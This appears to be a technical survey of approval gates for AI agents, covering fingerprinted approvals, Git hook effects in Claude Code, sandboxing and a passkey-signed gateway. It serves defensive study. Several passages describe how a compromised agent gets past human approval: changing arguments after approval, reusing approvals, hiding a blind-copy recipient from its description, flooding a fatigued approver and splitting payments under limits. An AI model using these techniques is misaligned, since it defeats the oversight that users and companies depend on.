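The arguments should be compared in the last step before the request is sent, not when the run resumes, because LangGraph may then rerun a node and CrewAI may run another hook. The comparison should also run outside the agent's process, since the agent can reach anything inside it. Kodathala and colleagues don't count this weakness in the audit's totals, because it follows from their definition and needs no test.

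A gate could perform the final steps like this:

```python
def execute(approval_id, tool, arguments):
    payload = canonicalise(tool, arguments)
    approval = approvals.claim(approval_id, sha256(payload))
    if approval is None:
        return "blocked"
    return send(payload, approval.idempotency_key)
```

Here `claim` looks for an unused, unexpired approval with this ID and this hash, and marks it as used in the same database transaction. The framework's `create_order` tool only forwards the order to the gate, which holds the credentials for V-118's ordering system. If a node rebuilds the order at 255 euros, the hash differs, `claim` finds no matching approval and the gate blocks the order. A company can add such a gate to any of the frameworks in the table, including the ones that failed.

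The payload may also stay the same while the tool changes. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) points out that an ordinary MCP call doesn't identify the software release that will execute it, so an update during the pause can change what the call does. For long waits, OpenAI suggests saving a version marker with the run so the program can load the run with compatible code. The gate could make approval conditional on the tool's version and require a new approval if the version has changed.

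### Rollback and reuse

After a crash, a company may restore an earlier copy of a run. The audit tested whether a used approval would then work again, and it did in the OpenAI SDK, LangGraph, ADK, Agno and Pydantic AI. These frameworks record in the run's own state that an approval has been used, so restoring an earlier copy erases that record. The approval itself has no nonce or expiry that would expose the reuse.

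In the monitor order, the company could receive 40 monitors even though both requests match the approved fingerprint. The OpenAI SDK compares arguments correctly and still has this weakness, so a developer has to test separately that each approval can be used only once. CrewAI's tool hook and AutoGen's approval function passed because they request approval again for every call.

In the code above, the gate's database records the use of the approval, so rolling back the agent's run doesn't make the approval valid again, but restoring an old backup of that database would. The idempotency key then provides a second defence, as long as V-118 still has a record of the key.

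LangGraph can also repeat an action without a rollback. If a node places the order and then fails before finishing, a retry may place the order again. LangChain recommends making such operations idempotent or having the external system remove duplicates.

### The approver's own edits

If the manager decides that 15 monitors are enough, LangChain's component lets her edit the call instead of approving or rejecting it. The edited call must use the same tool and fit its argument schema, and developers can disable editing for particular tools.

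Google's documentation includes a stricter example, a tool for requesting time off. The manager enters the number of days she approves, and the code grants that number or the number requested, whichever is smaller. Neither she nor anyone who forges her answer can increase the request.

An approver may edit an action, but the edited action needs a new fingerprint. The gate has stored h(A) for an order of 20 monitors, so an order for 15 won't match. The gate should therefore treat the edited order as a new proposed action and show the manager the complete order before recording her approval under the new hash.

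Seeing the complete result can reveal mistakes. If she changes only the quantity to 15 monitors, the order total stays at 4,800 euros instead of the correct 3,600. LangChain's component also ignores arguments that the tool doesn't declare, so a change entered under a misspelt optional field would disappear without an error.

The gate also has to verify that the manager made the edit. If a framework accepts new arguments from anyone who can resume the run, it can't distinguish her edit from an attacker's. The gate should accept edits only through the approval screen and under her login, and treat every other difference as a mismatch.

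The agent also needs a record of the edit. Before the tool's result, LangChain inserts a note that a reviewer replaced the call, with the arguments that ran and an instruction not to repeat the original call. Without that note, an agent that requested 20 monitors and got a confirmation for 15 might order five more. The gate would hold the extra order for approval, but the manager would have to reject something she had already ruled out. LangChain advises reviewers to edit conservatively because large changes can lead the model to call the tool again.

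### Unsigned approvals and later versions

Kodathala and colleagues read the runtimes' programming interfaces, without running a test, and found none that produces a signed approval record an outsider could verify. The frameworks store the decision as an unsigned value, such as `true`, in the run's state. That value isn't enough to settle a later dispute with V-118 over whether the manager approved 20 monitors or 15.

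The frameworks also leave the company to limit the number of approval requests. The auditors could measure this in seven rows, and none had a cap. In five runtimes, a single model turn produced 20 pending approvals.

These results describe what developers get by default. Kodathala and colleagues note that a team can close several of the gaps by displaying the arguments carefully, storing each approval with a nonce and resuming runs only from a trusted service. The gate or the approver's device would still have to add a signed record.

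The results also depend on the version. The auditors ran the same test on three releases of Agno, and all three executed calls whose arguments had changed after approval. Versions 3.0.9 and 3.0.10 also executed a call twice when someone repeated the approval, whereas 3.1.3 executed it only once. That looks like a partial fix, since a rollback still caused a second execution in 3.1.3. The auditors did not contact the maintainers. They published their test programs, which a company can run on its own versions before relying on a framework's approvals and again after each upgrade.

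## Coding agents, where the command matches and the effect does not

Running `npm install` or `git commit` can start scripts defined in the project, its dependencies or the computer's settings. A developer who approves the command doesn't see those scripts in its text, so the executed command can match the approved one byte for byte and still do things nobody approved.

*Approval Laundering*, a September 2026 working draft by Yang Wang of Fudan University, measures failures of this kind in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The tasks were harmless, and nobody had planted instructions in anything the agent read.

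### A commit with one file too many

Git keeps a history of a project's files. A developer *stages* the changes that belong together, and a commit saves them to the history. A repository can have a *pre-commit hook*, a script that Git runs before each commit. In this experiment the hook staged every changed file, a convention Yang Wang describes as common.

The approval covered one exact command, `git commit -m "wip"`. The repository contained a file of scratch notes with an unstaged edit that the developer did not mean to commit. In 9 of 20 runs (45%, 95% confidence interval 26% to 66%), the commit included the notes.

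In eight of those nine runs, the agent issued the approved command unchanged. In the ninth it added `&& git status`, and Claude Code accepted the longer command under the same approval. In ten of the other runs, the agent tried a narrower command, such as one committing only `app.py`, and Claude Code refused because the text didn't match. In the last run it never tried to commit.

So the notes were in every commit that went through, and the 45% mostly reflects how often the agent used the approved wording. The text comparison passed the command that did more than was approved, while blocking narrower ones.

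### Calls outside the approval and effects beyond it

Two different things can go wrong here. Let D(c) be true if the approval covers the call *c*. Let E(c, σ) be the effects of running *c* when the computer is in state σ, which includes its hooks and settings, and let P(c) be the effects that the approval permits. Yang Wang counts a failure when Claude Code runs *c* without asking again and

¬D(c) or E(c, σ) ⊄ P(c)

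In *admissibility divergence*, the approval doesn't cover the call. For example, a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) might use an approval that a person gave only to the main agent. In *effect divergence*, the approval covers the call, but running it does more than the approval permits. Eight of the nine commits with the notes showed effect divergence. The ninth, with the added command, showed admissibility divergence because Yang Wang's policy requires an exact match.

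The draft sorts failures into six classes. Five each correspond to a part of the approval or the call, and the sixth concerns the text the approver reads. The tool class has two rows because Yang Wang tested it in two ways.

| Class | What happened in the test | Failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An approved test command started a process that read a file the approval didn't name | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
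| Argument | A hook added the notes to the approved commit | 9 of 20 | 26–66% |
| Temporal | A new session used a saved "always allow" rule | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
| Tool, different tool | An agent with permission to fetch from one website tried to reach another address through the shell | 0 of 19 | 0–17% |
| Tool, same name | The name `cat` led to a different program, which wrote to a file | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
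| Delegation | A subagent used the main session's approval | 18 of 19 | 75–99% |
| Semantic | The description of a command omitted the file it touched | 2 of 20 | 3–30% |

In one of the same-name runs, the model declined to write through `cat`, reasoning that it had permission only to read. But the substitute program had already written to the file when the model used it to read.

These rates apply to the test environments and don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary work. Yang Wang planted the hook, the files and the substitute program, and judged each run against a written policy on what an approval covers. Wang did not ask developers what they thought they had approved. The policy matters most for the temporal class, because it limits an approval to the session in which someone gave it, while a developer who clicks "always allow" may well want it to carry over to later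 sessions. The test also used a rule written into the settings beforehand, not one saved in a real earlier session. The semantic result comes only from checking for file names, so it can miss a description that names the right file but is still misleading.

The study covers one product with one model, and nobody has peer-reviewed it. Every run in the main study began with a summary of an earlier session in the agent's context, so the runs weren't fully independent and the intervals may be too narrow. Yang Wang tried to repeat the study on OpenAI's Codex CLI but found no approval step for individual calls in its scriptable mode.

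*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper with a similar title, compares approval records with what the approved commands did in public software projects. It sorts effects into six broad kinds: starting processes, changing files, changing environment settings, using the network, using containers and calling MCP tools. In 10 of 11 executions, the record omitted at least one kind of effect. In the web tool Vite, for instance, an approved package installation also ran a setup script and wrote a file.

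This standard counts a missing effect as a failure even when most developers would already know about it, such as an installation writing files. When Zhang and colleagues added general knowledge about each command to the record, the number of cases with a missing effect fell from 10 to 2. In both remaining cases, the agent had called a documentation tool that also used the network, and only the project's configuration file showed that it did.

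### The Approval Token

Yang Wang's proposed defence is a keyed hash over seven fields:

token = HMAC_k(principal, agent_id, session_id, tool, SHA-256(arguments), scope, expiry)

The principal is the person who approved, and the scope is the rule or exact command she approved. Before each tool call, a separate program computes the hash from the call's own fields and denies the call unless a stored token matches. An earlier version of the formula left out the agent and the session, so a subagent's call would have produced the same hash as the main agent's.

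When a developer approves a wildcard rule such as `npm run test *`, no exact command exists yet, so the arguments field contains a hash of the rule's text. Any command that fits the rule then passes.

To test the token, Yang Wang took the recorded calls from 118 runs and computed what the check would have decided:

| Class | Failures without the token | Failures with the token |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
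| Temporal | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Argument | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Scope | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Semantic | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Tool, different tool | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

The replay didn't include the same-name test. The token stopped only one argument failure, the commit with `&& git status` added, because the token requires an exact match, whereas Claude Code allowed an extension.

The statistical test counts only the runs whose outcome changed. If the token made no difference, 18 changes all in the same direction would occur by chance about 8 times in a million. A single change is no evidence either way. The temporal result depends on an invented session number, because Claude Code's saved rules don't record which session a person approved them in.

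A replay can't show what the agent would have done after a denial. In six live runs, three for delegation and three for the temporal class, the token check blocked every attempt it was meant to block, but no session finished its task. Yang Wang did not test whether the token can permit legitimate delegation, so a check that refused every subagent would get the same zero in the table.

The prototype also stores its key in a file that the agent's user account can read. An agent that read the key could forge tokens, so the prototype doesn't protect the gate from the agent.

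### Why a better hash of the call would not help

Suppose an agent runs `git commit -m "wip"` under the same approval in two repositories, one with the hook that stages every file and one with no hook. All seven fields are the same, so the hashes are too, and any check based on the hashes must treat the two commits alike. Allowing both lets the notes into the repository with the hook, while denying both blocks a commit that would have done exactly what the developer wanted.

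Zhang and colleagues prove this for every rule that sees only the approval record, including rules that decide at random. Suppose a rule allows the commit with probability *p*. It is right with probability *p* in the repository without the hook and 1 − *p* in the repository with it. These probabilities add up to 1, so the rule can't always be right in both repositories.

The gate needs something that differs between the two repositories, either the hook itself or what the hook does. A longer hash, a stricter comparison of the command's text or a better parser wouldn't help, because the text of `git commit` doesn't contain the hook, whereas the wrappers that CAVA parses include the wrapped command in their text.

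Hashing the hook is less useful than hashing V-118's account number, because a hook is a program, and its hash shows whether it has changed but doesn't show what it will do.

### What each remedy can catch

In all of the measured effect failures, the hook, script or substitute program was in place before the approval. Comparing the computer's state at approval with its state at execution would therefore have caught none of them, as Yang Wang points out. A remedy has to reveal what is already there, detect later changes, or limit what the command can do:

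| Remedy | The hook, script or program is already there at approval | It changes after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the program's path | Helps only if the approver checks the path | The gate still runs the program at the approved path |
| Hashing scripts and configuration | Helps only if the approver reads them | The gate blocks the command |
| Running from a snapshot | No help | The change has no effect |
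| Sandboxing | Blocks effects outside set limits | Blocks effects outside set limits |
| Rehearsing the command | Shows the effect to the approver | The gate detects it if it compares effects again |

### Program paths, scripts and snapshots

When an agent runs `cat`, the shell searches the directories listed in PATH and runs the first program with that name. The gate can do this search itself, include the full path in the fingerprint and run exactly that path.

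OpenClaw is the runtime whose code Kodathala and colleagues read but did not run. According to its *Exec approvals*, an approval for a command on a connected machine covers the working directory, the exact arguments, any specified environment variables and, where applicable, the program's path. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-q399-23r3-hfx4* (2026) reports that older versions did not fix which program a bare name referred to. Users can also write rules with full paths. A rule for `/opt/homebrew/bin/rg` accepts only the program at that location, while a rule for the bare name `rg` accepts whichever program of that name is found through PATH.

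A fixed path alone wouldn't have caught the substitute `cat`, because the substitute was already there. The approver would have had to notice an unusual directory. Somebody could also replace the program at the approved path. A hash of the program file would detect this, but every software update would then require a new request.

The gate can hash scripts in the same way. When a command runs a script, OpenClaw tries to identify the file and tie the approval to it. If the file changes before execution, OpenClaw denies the run. If it can't identify exactly one file, it doesn't allow an approved run. These rules came after advisories listed by GitLab and OSV, a public vulnerability database, which show that earlier versions checked scripts only for certain interpreters. OpenClaw still calls the file check best-effort because a script can load other files that the approval doesn't cover.

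OpenAI's Codex also has hooks, which are scripts that it runs at set points in a session. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, a user must review a new hook before it can run. Codex stores the user's decision with a hash of the hook's definition and skips the hook if the hash changes. Hooks that a company's administrators install are exempt.

This protects Codex's hooks but not Git's. The hash covers the hook's definition, which often only names a script file, so a company should test whether editing that file triggers a new review.

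Hashing is awkward for coding agents because their job is to change files. If approval of `npm run test` covered every test file, each edit to a test would require a new approval. The gate could hash only the files that determine what else runs, such as `package.json`, build scripts and Git hooks, but an agent could still change what the approved command does by editing the test files.

Running from a *snapshot* avoids some of these false alarms. The gate copies the project when the developer approves the command and runs the command on the copy, so later edits neither affect the run nor invalidate the approval. This also prevents a file from changing between when it is checked and when it is used. OpenClaw applies this idea to the command by storing and reusing the approved command and directory, but for the script it checks whether the file has changed.

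The work a snapshot requires depends on the task. A test run needs only a copy with the right packages installed. A commit or a code change also has to be merged back into the real project, where the agent or the developer may have edited the same files in the meantime. A snapshot of local files does not cover remote services.

### Sandboxing

A *sandbox* limits which files and network addresses a program can use. Claude Code has one for shell commands, and Anthropic's *Sandboxing* presents it as a way to set limits in advance instead of asking the developer about each command. The developer essentially approves a limited range of effects.

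The sandbox applies to the scripts that a command starts, which the fingerprint does not cover. According to University of Vermont support documentation updated on 31 August 2026, the sandbox's file limits cover shell commands and all their child processes. The operating system enforces these limits whatever the command does, whereas Claude Code checks its permission rules before a tool runs. The sandbox could therefore have stopped the scope failure if its settings had denied access to the file. It does not cover Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, which needs its own rule.

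Checks before a tool call can also miss calls. As of May 2026, OpenAI described the hooks that run before Codex's tool calls as a guardrail rather than a complete boundary, because they missed some shell calls and Codex could often do the same work with another tool. If such a hook returned "ask", Codex reported an error and continued the call, so a gate that relied on "ask" would have let the command run without approval.

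A sandbox needs both file and network limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that an agent with free network access could leak secret keys, and one with free access to files could escape the sandbox and reach the network. Setup also takes some work. On Linux, Anthropic lists two packages the sandbox needs, one for isolating files and one for routing network traffic. Commands that need other directories or servers will fail until somebody widens the limits.

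The sandbox probably wouldn't have kept the notes out of the commit. A commit has to read the project's files, which included the notes, and write to the project's history. Directory limits can't distinguish a file the developer meant to commit from one she didn't.

### Predicting the effect or rehearsing it

Zhang and colleagues built a program that reads a project's configuration files, scripts and hooks, and predicts a command's effects before anyone approves it. They tested it on workflows from 18 public repositories, of which 17 ran. The program predicted the exact set of effects in 13, compared with 9 for predictions from the command alone, and missed 3 effects instead of 10.

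The prediction is fast, with a median of about 88 milliseconds when run as a hook, but under the policy, it led to an extra approval request in 17 of the 18 cases. In nine of those, the command then had no kinds of effect beyond those its text suggested.

The categories are also too broad for the commit. A commit changes files anyway, so the label "file" would be the same with or without the notes. A warning that names the pre-commit hook would be more useful, because the developer could then read the hook.

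For a more specific answer, the gate can rehearse the command by running it in a sandbox, on a disposable copy of the project, and listing the files that changed. A Terraform plan gives a similar preview for servers and networks, although Terraform computes the changes instead of trying them out. The rehearsal has to include the hooks. `git commit --dry-run` lists the files to be committed but doesn't run the pre-commit hook, so it would have left out the notes.

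For commits, the gate can compare the effect itself by hash. Git already computes a hash, called the *tree hash*, over the names and contents of all the files that a commit records. The procedure would be:

1. The gate computes the tree hash of the staged files and shows the developer which files have changed.
2. She approves that list, and the gate stores the hash with her approval.
3. The agent commits, and the hook runs.
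4. The gate compares the new commit's tree hash with the stored one before it allows anyone to push the commit to a server.

If the hook has added the notes, the hashes differ and the developer can undo the commit. The hashes also differ if the hook has only reformatted code, so a team with such a hook should do a trial commit first and approve the resulting hash.

This works because a commit stays on the developer's computer until somebody pushes it, so the gate can check the result while it is still easy to undo. The gate can't do this for an email or an order placed with V-118, because each takes effect as soon as it is sent.

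## A tested approval gateway with fingerprints and trusted display

The manager therefore has to judge an email or an order before it goes out, based only on what her screen shows. If the agent writes the text on her screen, she may approve a description that doesn't match the action, in which case the gate hashes, compares and executes an action she never saw.

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called Agent Step-Up (ASU) as a reference design for their experiments. It includes both the fingerprint and the trusted display. In online banking, a step-up is an extra check that the bank requires only for risky transactions.

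### From tool call to signed approval

The agent sends its tool call to the gateway, which runs on a separate machine and holds the credentials. The gateway rewrites the call as an *effect descriptor*. For the monitor order, with field names chosen here for illustration, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "version": 2,
  "tool": "create_order",
  "class": "pay",
  "arguments": {
    "vendor_id": { "type": "account", "value": "V-118" },
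    "item": { "type": "text", "value": "monitor" },
    "quantity": { "type": "integer", "value": 20 },
    "total": { "type": "amount", "value": 480000 },
    "currency": { "type": "currency", "value": "EUR" }
  },
  "targets": ["V-118"],
  "principal": "manager-07",
  "session": "s-512",
  "agent": "purchasing",
  "origin": "user_turn",
  "issued": "2026-12-01T10:00:00Z",
  "expires": "2026-12-01T10:10:00Z"
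}
```

The class is one of eight, including read, delete, send and pay. The targets are all the recipients, accounts, web addresses and file paths in the arguments. The origin is the agent's own claim that a user asked for the action. The gateway can't verify this claim and displays that fact to the approver.

Besides normalising paths, addresses and commands, ASU rejects web addresses that contain login details. When it runs the tool on its own machine, it follows symbolic links (file names that point to other files) so that the descriptor names the real file. A call may contain only one amount and one currency, and the gateway never adds amounts together. The monitor order has a unit price and a total, so its schema would have to declare only one of them as the amount.

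A policy then allows the call, refuses it or asks for approval. Reasons to ask include a new recipient, a large amount and a destructive action. If approval is necessary, the procedure is:

1. The gateway hashes and stores the descriptor, and gives the agent only an identifier.
2. The manager opens the approval page on her phone. The gateway sends it to her directly and builds the *card*, the summary she reads, from the descriptor.
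3. If she approves, her phone signs a challenge with a *passkey*, a private key that stays on the device.
4. The gateway verifies the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
5. The agent returns with the identifier, and the gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored descriptor.

Passkeys normally log people in to websites by signing a random challenge. ASU computes the challenge from the action instead:

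c = H(JCS({tag, h(A), approval identifier, nonce, g}))

Here g is the hash of the standing permission the manager has granted, or null if there is none. Because c depends on h(A), an ordinary passkey signature also covers the order.

Commercial products have started to use this construction. Kite's *Passkey security overhaul* (2026), a release note for a service with agent sessions and wallets, describes a passkey challenge that commits to the action type, the target and a hash of the parameters. Operators can switch the check off for individual action types.

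### Why a correct fingerprint can protect the wrong action

A passkey signs the challenge but doesn't display it. The manager sees whatever the approval page shows, so her signature alone can't prove that she saw the order.

Kodathala and colleagues illustrate the problem with an email. A user asks an agent to send a report to their boss. The agent adds a blind copy to an outside address and tells the user everything about the email except the blind copy. If the user approves, the gate executes exactly the call it hashed, so h(B) equals h(A) and the comparison detects nothing.

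They gave this case to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved when they saw the agent's description, and all 15 refused when they saw a card built from the call. ASU builds its card by these rules:

- It quotes each value and gives its type, so `true` and `"true"` look different.
- It replaces invisible characters with visible markers and shortens long values with a warning.
- It lists every recipient, account, address and path in the title.
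- It shows argument names under a fixed prefix, so an argument called "Target" can't pass for one of the gateway's own labels.
- It flags commands that contain a program to run.
- It puts the agent's explanation in a closed box marked as untrusted.

Different descriptors must also produce different cards. *Elicitation*, MCP's feature for asking the user a question, doesn't meet this requirement in form mode because the server writes the question. In a test with the MCP Python SDK, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the user accepted. Fingerprinting the payments wouldn't have helped the user tell them apart. MCP's specification directs sensitive requests to a different mode.

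### Simulated approvers, not people

No human subjects took part in any of the ASU experiments. The approvers were either simple programs or language models, so the success rates below don't measure how often people catch an attack. The programs followed these rules:

| Simulated approver | How it decides |
|---|---|
| Exact | Compares the whole card with the action that the user's task implies |
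| Partial reader | Reads the title, targets, amounts and warnings, and misses some differences |
| Careless | Approves 30% of requests without reading and compares the rest exactly |
| Trusting | Believes the agent's text whenever it is on the screen |
| Fatigued | Becomes more likely to approve with each request |

The miss rates are assumptions. For example, the partial reader misses a changed name before the @ in an email address 20% of the time, and a plainly different server name 5% of the time. The exact approver is better than any person because it is given in advance what the card should show.

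Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 scripted trials in which a fully compromised agent tried one technique at a time. They also replayed 609 pairs from AgentDojo, each combining a user's task with an injected attack. They compared nine forms of approval within the same gateway and counted an attack as successful only if a mock record of executed actions confirmed it.

### Changes after approval

Four of the scripted attacks begin after someone has approved an action. The agent changes the arguments, reuses the approval, applies a standing permission to a new recipient, or redirects a symbolic link to another file. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session instead of a particular action, but none succeeded against ASU.

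A one-time code also failed to stop changed arguments or a redirected link, because it doesn't identify the action it unlocks. A manager who typed the code to approve 20 monitors could have authorised an order for 200.

The design nearly guarantees these results, since ASU executes its own stored copy. They confirm that the software works as intended, but repeating the trials thousands of times adds little.

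### When the agent lies about the action

In the AgentDojo tests, the agent claimed to be performing the user's task while it requested the injected action. With the exact approver, the attack succeeded in 54% of cases when the card contained the agent's description (95% interval 42% to 65%). With ASU's card, it succeeded in 3% (0% to 11%). The remaining successes all involved actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

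This improvement depends on the approver reading the card:

| What the approver sees | Exact approver | Trusting approver |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's description | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Payee and amount only | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Full card with the agent's explanation | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Full card without the explanation | 0.03 | 0.05 |

For the trusting approver, ASU's full card was no better than the agent's own description, because the agent's explanation was still on the screen. A display showing only the payee and amount did better because it left the explanation out. A company can therefore improve its approval screen by removing the agent's text, at least for people who tend to believe it.

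### Amount and payee against the full card

There is some evidence that a less detailed display lets more attacks through. When the agent described its actions honestly, the partial reader let through 20% of the AgentDojo attacks when shown only the payee and amount, compared with 6% when shown the full card. The shorter display omitted an injected email's subject, body and any extra recipient.

The gateway hashed every argument in both cases, so the difference came from the display alone. Even with full hashing, a screen that shows only "4,800 euros to V-118" has the same gaps as a two-field fingerprint, so the approver has to see the other material fields as well.

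The figures don't show that the amount and payee are too little information to approve payments in general. AgentDojo includes many emails and messages, which those two fields barely describe, and the partial reader's miss rates are guesses.

### "Allow similar" grants

When the manager approves an action, ASU also lets her tick "allow similar". This creates a *grant*, a bounded approval. The gateway builds it from the action she has just approved and includes its hash in the challenge she signs. A grant applies to one tool in one session, with the recipient fixed, and has an expiry, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total.

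Kodathala and colleagues tested an agent that had a grant for status emails and tried to reach a new recipient:

| Simulated approver | Attack success without grants | Attack success with grants |
|---|---|---|
| Partial reader | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Careless | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Without a grant, the email to the new recipient appeared as an ordinary card, and the partial reader sometimes missed the changed address. With a grant, the gateway itself checked the recipient, which presumably explains the improvement. A careless approver did worse with grants because one unread card could authorise later actions as well as the current one.

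A grant is reasonable for repeat orders of cheap supplies with a low total. For a 4,800-euro order of monitors, it saves the manager one decision a month and could make a careless tap much more expensive.

### Language models as approvers

Some companies already let a language model approve an agent's actions. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that a model would review the coding agent's actions by default on most individual and team plans.

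Kodathala and colleagues compared displays for such approvers using 15 models from nine vendors. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks, four times under each of three displays. The 6,120 decisions cost $8.48 in total.

The models refused 30% of the attacks when they had only the agent's description and 98% when they had the trusted card, and every model improved. The card raised the refusal rate from zero to 100% for attacks that hid an extra recipient, falsely described the action or pushed text out of view. With the card, the models did worst when a substituted value was plausible and fully visible, such as an account number with two digits swapped, refusing 88% of those attacks.

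The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, and none when they saw the agent's description. Most of these refusals were an artefact of the test, because the emails and uploads contained dummy text such as `<report placeholder>`, which the card displayed and the description didn't. The models cited the dummy text in 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those 88 the rate would be about 2%. A real card would contain real text, but it could still show harmless details that look suspicious.

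Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Luna Pro both refused every attack on the card, but Gemini refused no harmless requests, while GPT-6 Luna Pro refused 39%. The test included only 11 harmless cases, so these figures are weak evidence of either model's everyday performance.

Unlike the simulated trusting approver, the language models weren't misled by the explanation box. Removing it changed at most two of any model's 34 decisions. The agent's text therefore seems to be more of a concern with human approvers, but these tests provide no data on them.

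### Approval fatigue

Some evidence suggests that people don't read most requests. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

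A Hyrax blog post reports a more direct test that Anthropic ran with 1,053 dangerous commands. Human testers blocked 143 (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The account is second-hand, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the block rates don't show how many harmless commands the classifier would also stop. Still, the drop during a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

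According to the same post, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. This suggests that people do read proposals when they get a few larger decisions instead of many small ones.

Poor displays also weaken user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports fall into both groups.

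A compromised agent can also exploit fatigue by *flooding*, or sending requests until the manager approves one. ASU combines identical requests, shows one card at a time in each session and blocks the agent after three refusals. These limits reduced the success rate of flooding against the partial reader from 100% to 45–60%.

A calculation gives a similar result. If the manager misses a bad request one time in five, an attacker with three attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With 30 attempts, the probability is 99.9%. Limiting the number of requests is worthwhile, but a careful manager would also treat the first suspicious request as a reason to stop the agent.

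Asking for approval less often helps only if the remaining requests cover the right actions. In a simulation of fatigued approvers, 35% of attacks succeeded when every action needed approval, and 62% succeeded when none did. Asking only about amounts and new payees lowered the rate to 31%, but most of the successful attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of these policies depends on how quickly approvers are assumed to tire.

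Only experiments with people can settle this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) offers a suitable design. Participants supervise an assistant through 18 actions in one simulated day. Some allow or deny each action, others answer only when the assistant is unsure, and the rest write standing rules first. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tests how 303 participants respond to warnings about an agent, ranging from a passive notice to an alert that stops their work. A similar trial of ASU could show real approvers the trusted card and the agent's description.

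### Actions that no single approval covers

Approval offers no protection when the policy doesn't require it. In one scripted attack, the agent split 500 dollars into ten payments of 50. Without a combined limit, the attack always succeeded. Requiring a new approval after five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes stopped it every time.

Other combinations are harder to detect by adding up amounts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that permitted actions can combine to do something the user has forbidden. For instance, the manager might approve copying the customer list to a project folder in the morning, then approve sharing that folder with V-118 in the afternoon. Both cards could be accurate, and both fingerprints would match. The paper recommends that the approval screen restate what the user wanted and show what the new action would complete.

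### What the phone adds

One version of the gateway showed the same card on the agent's own computer, with no phone and no signature. It performed as well as ASU in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and approver, and in every AgentDojo test. The three differences came from the "allow similar" option, which this version lacked.

Kodathala and colleagues report this as a negative result, but none of the experiments compromised the display on the agent's computer, so they couldn't show the phone's main advantage. If malicious code controls that computer, it can change the card or click the button itself. The phone also provides the signature that V-118 or an auditor can verify. A company that trusts its agent's computer and never has to prove an approval to outsiders may not need the phone.

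### What the formal proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues also modelled ASU in Tamarin with an agent that chooses every call and sees every signature. The tool proved that an executed action is one the human approved and that each approval causes at most one execution. Tying the execution to the human's decision requires three assumptions:

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The human decides from the card's trusted fields | The agent's explanation describes a small payment, and the human approves a large one |
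| Only the owner of the phone can register the first passkey | The agent registers its own passkey and approves its own actions |
| The approval page shows the action whose challenge it sends to the phone | The page shows one order and gets a signature for another |

They removed each assumption in turn, and Tamarin found the expected attack each time. The limit of one execution per approval holds without any of the three assumptions.

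The proof assumes that SHA-256 is collision-resistant and that different descriptors give different cards. The software tests the second assumption separately. The proof doesn't cover the free text that a grant leaves open. It also assumes that the manager reads the card, which is the hardest assumption to guarantee in practice because no protocol can enforce it.

### The Verifiable Action Card

On a web page, even the name of an action can be misleading. A button labelled "Save draft" might submit a payment through hidden fields. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser that reads the form behind a button and shows the real destination, recipient and amount on a card in the browser's own interface, which the web page can't alter. The default answer is "Deny".

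In the paper's notation, an ordinary confirmation shows f(ℓ, m), which depends on the page's label ℓ and the model's text m. An attacker can influence both. The Verifiable Action Card (VAC) instead shows g(θ(a), I), which depends on the action's real parameters θ(a) and the user's instruction I. The card adds a warning if the recipient or amount doesn't appear in the instruction.

When the browser sends the form, it compares the recipient and amount with the approved ones. This is close to the two-field rule in European payment law and has the same gaps. A file could change between approval and sending even though the card displayed its path. The published algorithm also keeps only one recipient, so a second address in the form replaces the first. ASU lists both.

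Irshad and colleagues tested VAC in 293 trials with five language models:

| Approval | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Confirmation based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

The approver was again a program that refused every action VAC marked as high-risk. The zero therefore shows that VAC flagged the attacks that reached it, but it doesn't show whether people would have heeded the warning. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 24 in most places but ten in one, and it leaves systematic tests of pages that change to future work.

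VAC shows that a trusted card is possible when the agent clicks buttons instead of calling a tool with named arguments. But it runs on one computer and produces no signature, so V-118 would have to rely on the company's claim that the manager approved.

### The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol

The closest design to the ASU gateway is the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, which Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) propose in *SUDP* so that an agent can use a password or key without ever holding it. They call this problem "Agent Secret Use" and also shorten it to ASU, but the two uses of the abbreviation are unrelated.

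In SUDP, a *custodian* outside the agent's control stores the secrets. The agent proposes an operation *o*, which states what to do, who may use the approval, when it expires and how many times it is valid. The user's passkey then signs

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

where r is a random token that the custodian accepts only once, and ‖ means joining the values. The custodian recomputes β from the operation it received, checks the signature and performs the operation itself. If somebody has changed the price, the check fails.

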